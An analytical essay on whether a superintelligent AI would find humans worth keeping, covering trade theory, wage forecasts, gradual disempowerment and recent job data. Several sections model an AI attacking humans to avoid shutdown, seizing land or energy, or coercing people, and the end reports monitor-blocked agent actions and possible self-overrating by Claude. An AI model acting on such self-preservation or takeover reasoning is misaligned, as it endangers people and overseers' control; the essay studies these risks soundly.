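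A positive-sum game does not guarantee this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living together gives the machine 100 and humans 20, while the machine would get 110 alone. Coexistence produces more in total, 120 against 110, but the machine still prefers to be alone. If it also cared about humans, and their survival was worth 15 to it, coexistence would be worth 115 to it and it would keep them. The compassion in the sixth step, rather than game theory, therefore gives the machine its reason to keep humans, and Wang and Ma do not explain how to instil that compassion.

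The philosopher John Searle argued that people create institutions by declaring that one thing counts as another, as a piece of paper counts as money. Wang and Ma suggest that humans gave themselves moral status by such a declaration and that a self-aware AI could do the same. But Searle's theory also requires other people to accept the declaration, so a man who prints his own banknotes cannot buy bread with them. A superintelligence might not accept the status humans declared for themselves, even if they had accepted its status.

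Wang and Ma list nine possible kinds of intelligent being, including genetically enhanced people, robots, swarms and characters in virtual worlds. Enhanced people, robots and swarms could live in harmony even after all unenhanced humans had died out.

### Losing a special place

Chenyang Li, a contributor to Song's collection of essays, does not try to save humans' special place. He recalls that Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin explained humans as a product of evolution and Freud cast doubt on human reason. AI now threatens the claim to superior intelligence. It is an unusual rival because engineers can build it to match whatever trait people next say sets them apart. Mencius thought humans were different because they cannot bear to see suffering, but a machine can be made to stop work when it detects suffering. Xunzi, another early Confucian, pointed to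 the human ability to form societies, but robots can coordinate too.

Li thinks this ends "humanity" as the name of a special essence, though the species can continue. He thinks people should treat what is essential to them as something that changes, and learn to live without being unique. In his view, they will probably merge with AI and will then be unable to return to their old condition. The *Zhuangzi* tells of a gardener who waters his plants with a jar and refuses a machine because it would spoil his simplicity. Li replies that the gardener is right only if simplicity is essential to being human. Li would celebrate the change, since people never were what they thought they were. He also wants people to keep developing AI for their own purposes and to make it as ethical as they see fit.

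Li's argument answers wounded pride well. Most people have never been the best at anything, and their friends do not value them less for it. But no one lost land or voting rights when Copernicus argued that the Earth orbits the Sun. AI could take away both a flattering belief and the power to decide, and Li's advice to build AI for human purposes assumes that people keep that power.

### A post on Earth

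Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been less sure what people would do next. In 2015 he hoped that humans would merge into a larger evolution. In 2024 he asked, "what will be left for us to do?" He has also imagined AI expanding into space while humans watch over the Earth.

In the 2015 hope, people share in whatever comes next, whereas in the picture of Earth and space they stay behind. Watching over the Earth would make them useful to the AI only if it wanted the planet looked after and could not do the job more easily itself. An AI that could settle other worlds could presumably leave a few sensors and repair robots on this one. People would also need the power to stop the AI from doing harm, because without that power they could only watch.

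Huang's picture therefore looks more like retirement with a title. That may still be a good life. People could care for forests, animals and one another, which would be useful to those who received the care. An AI with the rest of the solar system to work in might lose little by leaving the Earth alone, since the planet receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. But the AI would start on Earth and might want a great deal from it before leaving. During that time, people would depend on the AI's restraint and have little to offer in return.

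### Replacement and destruction

The writer Sherman Xie argued in 2025 that AI cannot replace humans but could destroy them. These dangers are separate because a machine would need a teacher's abilities to replace her but not to kill her. So even if Yuan's list of things machines cannot do were entirely correct, those limits would do little to protect humans from being destroyed. Humans could also be replaced without being destroyed. Huang's caretakers, for example, might live for centuries after machines had taken over all the work that mattered to the AI.

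Whether a machine can replace a person depends on what others want from that person. Zhang Xiaoyu's translator loses her customers if they want only the translation, but her children want her in particular, and neither a machine nor another woman will do. Her importance to them is of no use to a superintelligence that has no regard for the family, and it could still flood the valley where they live to cool its computers.

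## Humans as trading partners

A superintelligence that didn't care about the translator or her children might still find it worthwhile to hire her. This argument goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything with less labour. In his example, Portugal needs 80 workers to make a year's wine and 90 to make a year's cloth, while England needs 120 for the wine and 100 for the cloth. If Portugal trades its wine for England's cloth, Portugal gets its cloth with the work of 80 people instead of 90, and England gets its wine with the work of 100 instead of 120.

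### Worse at everything and still worth hiring

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 1,000 designs or 100 units of food, while a human can produce either one design or one unit of food. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up 10 designs for each unit of food it produces, while the human gives up only one. Because the human gives up less, economists say that she has a comparative advantage in food.

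Suppose a woman can produce either one unit of food or one design in an hour. An AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each unit of food it produces. If they trade one unit of food for 5 designs, she gets 5 designs for an hour of farming instead of the one she could have made herself, and the AI gives up 5 designs for the food instead of 10. Both gain at any exchange rate between 1 and 10 designs per unit of food, so being worse at everything does not make a partner useless.

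The AI gains little, however. Her hour of farming saves it the 36 seconds it would have needed to grow the same food, and if she asked for more than 10 designs in exchange, it would grow the food itself. The AI also has to want the food, which here stands for any product or service it could use, since an AI doesn't eat. If it wanted only designs, she would have nothing to sell, because she could not make designs fast enough to make up for anything the AI gave her in return.

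In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has more to find. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than any human, but that would mean using resources to steer repair robots instead of finding primes. It may therefore hire a person to look after the servers and pay her with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

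Salib and Goldstein think that a more powerful AI generally has more to gain from such bargains, because its time on its best task is worth more. In the food example, this depends on which task the AI gets better at, even if the human's skills stay the same. If the AI became ten times faster at designing, it would give up 100 designs for each unit of food it grew, so the human could ask for up to 100 designs per unit. If it became ten times faster at farming instead, it would give up only one design per unit, the same as the human, and neither would gain from trade.

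### When work no longer pays for food

The example so far leaves out the resources needed to keep the human alive. Suppose that the land and energy that sustain her would yield the AI 20 designs for every hour she works, while her hour of farming saves it at most 10. If the AI owns the land, it loses at least 10 designs an hour by keeping her there. If she has to rent the land in a market, she cannot afford it, because a wage that covered her upkeep would be more than her work is worth. She still has a comparative advantage in food, but the AI produces more by using the land and energy itself.

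A person's upkeep is also hard to reduce. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but crops turn at most about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so one person's diet takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that light would supply 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for one or two of today's most powerful AI chips. If an AI were short of land, a person living on her wages would have to do work worth as much to it as the work of those chips, and manufacturers keep improving the chips.

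Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, states this fear in ordinary economic terms. He assumes a technology that can replace human workers in every task, including new ones. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what people need to survive, and a two in three chance that this will happen within 100.

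He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>

L is the amount of labour, K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

wage = a × A × L<sup>a−1</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>

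Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful. If a is one half and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while everything else stays the same, the wage drops to a tenth of its old level. Barnett thinks something like this could happen quickly, because companies can add computing power much faster than anyone can double a railway network.

But AI workers would also build railways and invent things, so L, K and A would all grow. Barnett therefore adds a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land, with its own exponent c, and has the three exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow x-fold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of x<sup>−c</sup>. If c is 0.1, the wage halves when labour and capital each grow a thousandfold.

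That is a modest fall for such enormous growth, and doubling productivity through better technology would cancel it. The pessimistic forecast therefore depends on technology ceasing to improve while AI workers keep multiplying. Barnett argues that improvements must run out eventually, since growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>. This argument is convincing about the distant future, but his one-in-three estimate for the next 20 years rests more on judgement, and he admits that wages could keep rising for many years after such AI arrives.

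Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations kept pushing wages down to subsistence level. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people starved and the remaining workers became scarcer. AI workers would remove this floor, because they could keep working for a wage that covered only their electricity, even if no human could live on it. Barnett points out that this is compatible with comparative advantage, which shows that both sides gain from a trade but not that the weaker side gains enough to survive.

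A similar change happened to working horses in the United States, where farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A farmer with a tractor could still have found some useful job for a horse, but horses ate whether or not they worked. At their peak, horses and mules consumed the crops from roughly a quarter of the country's harvested land. Once tractors could do the ploughing, a farmer could sell those crops or grow something else. Most farmers stopped breeding replacements without setting out to get rid of horses as a species.

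Unlike horses, however, many people own land, shares or a claim on a pension. Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he thinks people could live well on investments, government support and charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off while their wages collapse. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. The woman in the example could stop farming and rent her land to the AI for up to 20 designs an hour. Even at the highest food price of 10 designs a unit, 20 designs would buy twice as much food as she could grow in an hour.

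A landowner whose labor was useless to a superintelligence could still live comfortably on rent, but only as long as the AI kept paying for land it might be able to take. People who owned nothing would depend on people who owned property, or on a government with the power and will to support them.

### Whether an AI would stay short of labour

The AI in the example hires a human because it can do only one thing at a time. If it can copy itself, one copy can make designs while another grows food, and a third can do any new job people think of. Salib and Goldstein accept that copying would remove the shortage of time. They reply that every copy needs chips and electricity, so the AI would run short of those instead. The economist Noah Smith, whose argument they take up, expects human work to stay valuable for this reason.

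Restrepo (2025) models this idea mathematically in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI can do every job given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute grows without limit but is finite at any moment. A worker frees the compute that AI would have needed to do her job, and in a competitive market she earns what that compute could have produced elsewhere. In the food example, she frees 36 seconds of the AI's time and earns 10 designs.

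He also points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one ends up doing both kinds of work, and its costs set the price. People often misread Ricardo as saying that each side will specialise completely, so that humans keep the jobs in which they have a comparative advantage. A growing AI economy could not leave an essential job, such as producing energy, to a fixed number of humans, because the shortage would soon hold everything else back. Restrepo expects AI to do all such "bottleneck" work, with or without human help. People might keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance.

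If the AI pays 10 designs for each unit of food, the human gets the whole gain from trade, and the AI is no better off than if it had grown the food itself. If the price is near 1 design, the AI gains most and the human gains almost nothing. The more the human is paid, the less reason the AI has to keep her, which is a problem for the idea that usefulness would protect people.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that sectors that rely on slow human work could take a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago. In Restrepo's model the effect is limited, because listeners switch to machines once human musicians charge more than the compute needed to replace them costs. Some listeners might refuse to switch at any price, but a superintelligence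 would not be among them unless its training had given it a preference for human work. Salib and Goldstein call that possibility speculative.

Wages in the model never reach zero, but they become a negligible part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Using the higher brain estimate, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total computation. He writes that "we would not be missed" in that world, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

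He still thinks workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what people produce now and earn their old wages. He acknowledges that this argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and adds that people would earn more from any land they owned.

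His disagreement with Barnett is therefore mostly about which resource runs short. Salib and Goldstein argue that the future of trade depends on the same question. An AI short of chips can pay people in food and energy, which it has to spare, to do chores while it uses its chips for something better. An AI short of energy saves energy by doing the chores itself, and has a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very powerful AI would solve the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI short of chips also has a reason to build chip factories, and every new chip needs power, so the chip shortage that makes humans useful could lead to an energy shortage in which supporting them uses energy the AI needs.

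Frontier AI labour may be scarce for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once if the agents use the most advanced models. The world has more than three billion human workers. But with efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents.

Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that now takes 200 dollars of compute a day would take about 15 dollars after one year and just over 1 dollar after two. On Restrepo's account, the ceiling on a worker's wage would fall with it if she could do nothing harder. The estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games, so it may not apply to jobs such as plumbing. Restrepo assumes that the improvement stops at some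 point, but before then wages could fall low enough to cause great hardship, even if they stay above zero.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Many people consider this economics irrelevant because humans are far more capable than ants and do not trade with them. In "We Don't Trade with Ants", the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, and carry glue to cracks that nobody can reach. They could also tunnel for a pipe so that nobody has to dig up the garden, check inside a wall for smoke, or spy.

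Grace estimates what ants would charge. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses that $5 a day would attract them. She then considers a job at which ants have little advantage, sweeping the floor of a small cafeteria. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram dead animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the cafeteria floor collects about 50 grams of crumbs. The colony could therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

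She concludes that people don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, and an ant might forget an agreement within five minutes. A very simple message would be enough to start trading. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. Humans and an AI would not face this obstacle, since they can already talk to each other.

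The ants in Liu Cixin's novel can talk, so they sell delicate work to the dinosaurs and can go on strike. But the dinosaurs buy this work because they are too clumsy to do it themselves. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that humans will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to people. She expects humans to keep some niche jobs for a period before that, but nobody can say how long it would last.

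Being able to talk does not help a worker once a purpose-built machine does the job better. If a factory could make robot ants that cleaned pipes for $1 a day, a colony of talking ants that charged $5 would lose the work. People have used ants for work without talking to them. Chinese citrus growers have put weaver ants in their trees for well over a thousand years to eat the insects that damage the fruit. Many growers switched to chemical sprays when these became available, even though the ants were still good at the work, and they would have switched even if the ants could talk.

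Supervising people also takes time. Each hour the human farmer works saves the AI 36 seconds. If the AI spends 40 seconds of that hour telling her what to grow and checking the result, it would do better to grow the food itself. A superintelligence could presumably write very clear instructions and give the same ones to millions of people. But the less each person's work is worth, the less time the AI can spend supervising them before it would do better to do the work itself.

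Grace's best reply is that even a creature without skills can be worth paying to move out of the way. For example, a householder could give ants honey to leave her kitchen. Their absence is all they can offer her, and in the terms used here it reduces upkeep and threat rather than adding use. The trade is worthwhile for her only while honey is cheaper than poison. Giving ants honey whenever they came indoors might also attract more of them, which would give her a reason to look for a permanent solution.

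### Taking instead of trading

Ricardo compared trading with not trading, and assumed that neither country could take the other's wine or cloth by force. An AI much stronger than humans could poison or rob them instead of trading.

Suppose the woman owns land that would yield the AI 20 designs an hour, and the AI gains 5 designs an hour by trading with her. If it seized the land, it would lose 10,000 designs once but then gain 15 more designs an hour than it would by trading, so it would make up the loss in 667 hours, or about four weeks. The prospect of such a loss protects the weaker side only if the loss is large compared with everything the stronger side could gain afterwards.

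Labour is harder to take by force than land. Grace notes that people who attacked an ant colony would get a little dirt and food, and would lose any work the ants could have done for them. They would lose that work because nobody can give ants orders. For thousands of years, slave owners could take other people's labour by force, partly because slaves understood their threats. The shared language that lets humans and AI trade would also let an AI coerce humans.

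Salib, who teaches law, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change the law so that trade pays better than conflict. They begin with the present position, in which an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI has goals somewhat different from its own has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. An AI that has been switched off cannot pursue its goals, so it has a reason to disable people first. Salib and Goldstein give the resulting game these payoffs:

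| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Chen described between countries, but between humans and machines. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1,000. The figures are invented, but the argument depends only on their order.

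Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving it only a right not to be deleted. If an obedient AI with this right got 1,500 and the owners exploiting it got 3,500, the AI would do better to obey than to fight. But this arrangement works only for some payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to share, since the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and the owners need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The owners would also do better by breaking their promise not to delete the AI, so the AI could expect them to break it.

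They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. Ordinary sales are small enough for courts to enforce, for example by making a buyer pay for a vaccine or a seller hand over the computing time it promised. In the model, each side gets 3 from every completed sale. If neither side attacks, each has 5,001 after 1,667 sales, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

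Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Those groups needed each other's business and could hurt each other. Salib and Goldstein's notes also include a less encouraging case, in which the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants of Jewish descent, although this drove away much of the trade the country depended on. The Inquisition kept what it took, and others bore most of the loss. Similarly, if there are many AIs, one might gain from robbing people whose work mattered mainly to the others.

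The calculation also counts a sale in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that an AI that cared less about the future would simply need more sales before trade became the better choice. This is true only if it cares slightly less. Suppose each round counts for δ times as much as the one before. Trading forever is then worth 3/(1 − δ), as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the last, the total never passes 300, however many sales there are. With one sale a day, trade is the better choice as long as the AI discounts the future by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one sale a year, the AI has to discount it by less than 0.06 per cent a year. Endless trade could therefore prevent conflict in this model only if the sales were frequent and valuable enough.

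Even with patient players, attacking remains reasonable for a side that expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which each hunter does best by helping to catch the stag, but only if the others help too. They hope that contract rights would show the AI that humans intend to cooperate. This signal would be more believable if humans had something to lose by failing to cooperate.

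### When humans have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein say that their scheme fails once humans have nothing to offer. If the AI gains nothing from each trade, continuing to trade doesn't help it, and it does better by taking what people have.

Trade could break down long before that. Salib and Goldstein note that it lasts only if the game has no known end. If both sides know that human work will be worthless to the AI after a certain date, the AI would attack in the last round, because attacking would give it 5,000 instead of 3. Trade would then unravel back to the first round, just as Zhang's civilisation contract does if everybody knows which intelligence will be the last. If nobody knows the date, trade can continue, but with these payoffs only if the chance of human work becoming worthless in any given round is below about 0.1 per cent. An AI that was designing better workers,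 however, would have a fairly good idea of the date.

Salib and Goldstein suggest several legal duties for AIs, including one meant to push that date back. It could forbid AIs from getting better at jobs that AIs value and humans do best, much as Wang and Zhang would reserve some work for people. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight or to improve themselves. These rules might help with AIs of what they call moderate power, which could lose a war with humans and still benefit from human courts and customers. Against an AI strong enough to ignore both, they concede, the rights people grant make no difference: "We are dead either way." They argue that comparative advantage could keep some superintelligences out of this group, but only while those machines lacked something that people could supply without using up more of it than they supplied.

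People with no useful skills could still sell land and minerals, but after the AI had bought what it wanted, they would have nothing more to offer. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein consider a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if the AI took over. The AI would then lose more by removing people, but people would be no more useful to it.

How much humans could gain from such a threat depends on their odds of winning and on how much a war would destroy. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI would instead win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, so it would have no reason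 to accept a peace that left humans more than about 2 per cent. That might be enough for eight billion people to live on, but they would receive it only because they could still do damage, and the AI would have good reason to reduce that ability.

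## What happens when states and firms no longer need people

Most people owe part of what they have to being needed by others. Employers pay workers who could otherwise leave, and governments listen to people who pay taxes and serve in the army. According to Roman tradition, the plebeians walked out of the city in 494 BC and refused to fight until the patricians let them elect tribunes to defend them. If machines took over the work and the fighting, ordinary people would lose this leverage, even if other humans still ran everything and no superintelligence existed.

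In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of humanity might lose control this way even if AI improves slowly and no machine seeks power, because AI would become the more competitive choice for almost every role, including worker, adviser, artist and companion. Most stories of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden defeat, in which machines outwit people or turn on them together.

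### How being needed gives people influence

In the economy, a worker can influence her employer by striking or resigning, and she influences what firms make by spending her wages. If a machine does her job for less, she loses both kinds of influence. A firm that kept her on out of kindness would have to charge more than its rivals. Managers face the same pressure, because a company that waits for a person to approve every decision loses customers to a competitor whose AI decides in a second. Firms could end up making very little for people and selling mostly to each other, with data centres buying chips and chip factories buying electricity.

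The state depends on people for taxes, administration and force. In February 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators in Petrograd joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Automated police would not change sides, and automated clerks would not leak a shameful document. Elections might continue, but politicians who relied on AI to draft and explain laws would understand less and less of what they voted for.

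Culture has depended on living people to hold ideas and pass them on. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, shrank from several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful today. AI systems could keep producing and spreading an idea even if its human followers fared badly. Companies would still compete for people's attention, but an AI companion can hold a lonely man's attention without doing him any good.

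Normally people can use one institution to correct another. Voters can make a government tax a company, and journalists can embarrass both. Suppose a town's only mill replaces its workers with robots. The council gets most of its revenue from the mill, so it hesitates to tax the mill more. The local newspaper loses its subscribers and survives on articles that the mill's AI writes for free. Along with their wages, the townspeople have lost much of their influence over the council and the newspaper, the two institutions that might have helped them get something back.

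### Oil states and the intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and large companies have two incentives to look after ordinary people: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power.

Suppose a government spends 100 on a girl's education and later collects 150 in extra tax on her wages. It gains 50 even if it does not care about her. If AI takes the jobs and the extra tax falls to zero, the government loses 100 on every child. It will then keep paying only if it values her education for her own sake, or if she and her parents can vote it out of office.

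Governments that live on oil or minerals are already in roughly this position. Countries rich in natural resources have, on average, grown more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Rulers who can sell oil have less reason to build schools, since an educated population adds little to their income. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it would keep improving, while oil runs out, and because it could also replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs.

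However, resource-rich countries vary widely around the average. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, contrasts the success of Norway and Botswana with the failure of Nigeria and Venezuela. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) call Norway the prime example of a country that has combined great resource wealth with high growth and low inequality. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

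Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before anyone found oil there. This suggests that voters can keep control of a windfall if they already control the state when it arrives, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what a democracy would do if it no longer needed people.

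Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison because both were very poor in the 1970s, each had one ruler for decades afterwards, and each later earned a little over 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources. By 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 per thousand births to 9, while in Equatorial Guinea it was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers, including Oman's, to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

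Their remedy includes technology that keeps ordinary people economically relevant. That could help as long as people with AI tools can do something that AI cannot do alone. If machines come to do everything better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think what technology would keep people relevant.

### Whether owners and voters could stay in charge

People can have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Shareholders receive dividends from companies they could not run. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader said that he has little idea what his shares are doing, but that companies still work largely for their owners.

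A critic develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. If human wages disappear and machines own nothing, all income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies would push them down, or governments could tax away more than half of them. Humans with money would still decide which films and companions sold well. The critic also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power. They are few enough to negotiate with one another, and their AI systems, if honest, would warn them.

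This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it offers little comfort to most people. The critic accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated, and guesses that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to well-designed machines. People without shares would still have votes, but the state respects the votes of pensioners, who no longer work, partly because it needs the workers and soldiers who would object if it didn't.

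Owners may not be safe permanently either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them to the landed aristocracy, who owned nearly everything before the Industrial Revolution and lost their dominance to people who built factories. The comparison is better evidence that owners would lose power than that they would lose their livelihood, since some of Britain's richest families still live on land their ancestors owned. The cases also differ because the factory builders were people who could own things, while an AI that the law treats as property cannot accumulate a fortune.

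If the law allowed AI systems to own capital, the human share of wealth could slowly shrink. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems own 1 per cent. Both earn the same return, but people spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year while the AI systems reinvest everything. The ratio of human to AI wealth then halves about every 34 years, and the two are equal after about 227 years. A modest tax on the AI systems would prevent this, if people could still collect it.

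The critic thinks such slowness would give people time to notice the problem and respond, with help from AI. But the same notes also describe how people might fail to do so. In that scenario, about 20 AI companies compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells the truth. People grow fond of AI systems that pursue their own aims, and come to think it generous to let them use a growing share of the world's resources. Most people prefer not to hear about what is happening, although everyone can see it.

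The critic also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since a well-designed AI could be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced. The AI's decisions may be better, but Zhao Tingyang would answer that people ruled by a kind overlord have still lost their sovereignty.

### Di Dongsheng on paying those who make trouble

Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, reaches similar conclusions while doubting that superintelligence will ever arrive. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), he thinks machine ability may approach the "singularity" that American companies hope for without reaching it, but he still expects AI to make most people's labour unnecessary. He thinks AI will destroy jobs without replacing them, because robots will also build and repair other robots. Cars, by contrast, put coachmen out of work but created far more jobs for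 drivers, mechanics and road builders.

Employment would then become a privilege. Di expects humanity to split into two groups. The people who control AI would be healthy, clever and long-lived, while the people controlled by AI would be poor and live inside a carefully designed illusion. Most people would contribute to society by consuming and by giving one another "emotional value".

Buying from a firm does not make a person useful to it. Suppose the firm pays 100 in tax, the government gives her the money, and she spends it all on the firm's products. The firm gets its 100 back but has used 60 worth of energy and materials to make the products, so it would have been 60 better off without her.

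Di doubts that the abundance Marx hoped for would bring harmony. Under socialism the rule was "distribution according to labour" (按劳分配). Di changes one character to get "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), under which the groups that most alarm the rulers receive the largest subsidies. This is close to Eibl and Hertog's account of Oman. In such a society, people's income would depend on the threat they posed, and the rulers would have to keep deciding whether paying them was cheaper than suppressing them. People too old, ill or peaceable to frighten anyone would get the least.

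### How far machines have replaced people

Statistics on jobs and tasks give some idea of how close employers are to needing no human workers, but they cannot show what humans would be worth to a superintelligence, because they describe an economy that people still run. Drago and Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring entry-level workers and then lay off existing staff in waves, from the bottom of the company upward. By late 2026, there was some evidence of the hiring freeze but little evidence of the layoffs.

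Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others by September 2025. When they revised the paper in August 2026, with data to June, the gap had widened to 19 per cent. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

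The 19 per cent gap combines a fall in some occupations with a rise in others, so it does not mean that a fifth of the jobs disappeared. Newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study, explains that young people's employment fell by 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the less exposed ones, which produces the gap because 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show it less clearly. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

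Germany's figures look similar. The number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent, from 279,000 in mid-2022 to 239,000 in early 2026, according to research by the ifo Institute in Munich described in Infostart's *Gazdaságkutató* (2026). The institute calculates that there are about 34,000 fewer of these workers than it would otherwise have expected. But total employment rose by 1.8 per cent in those occupations and fell by 6.4 per cent in the least exposed ones, such as cleaning and building. The researchers note that an ageing population and longer studies could also explain part of the fall among the young.

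In a wider study of all 27 EU member states, the EU agency Eurofound could not confirm that AI had disproportionately harmed young workers, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for people under 30, and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional fall. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had dropped more in occupations more exposed to AI. Yet firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms did.

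AI companies report much faster change in their own work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude does none of the measured work entirely by itself.

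Anthropic reports these figures about itself, and Claude helped to produce them. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each one was. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the figures could be too high.

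The index also does not count how often supervisors have to step in. Anthropic reports that in August an automatic safety monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' actions, and a second system passed roughly 50 cases a week to human reviewers. These are checks for dangerous behaviour, so the figures would not include cases where a researcher rewrites a badly designed experiment.

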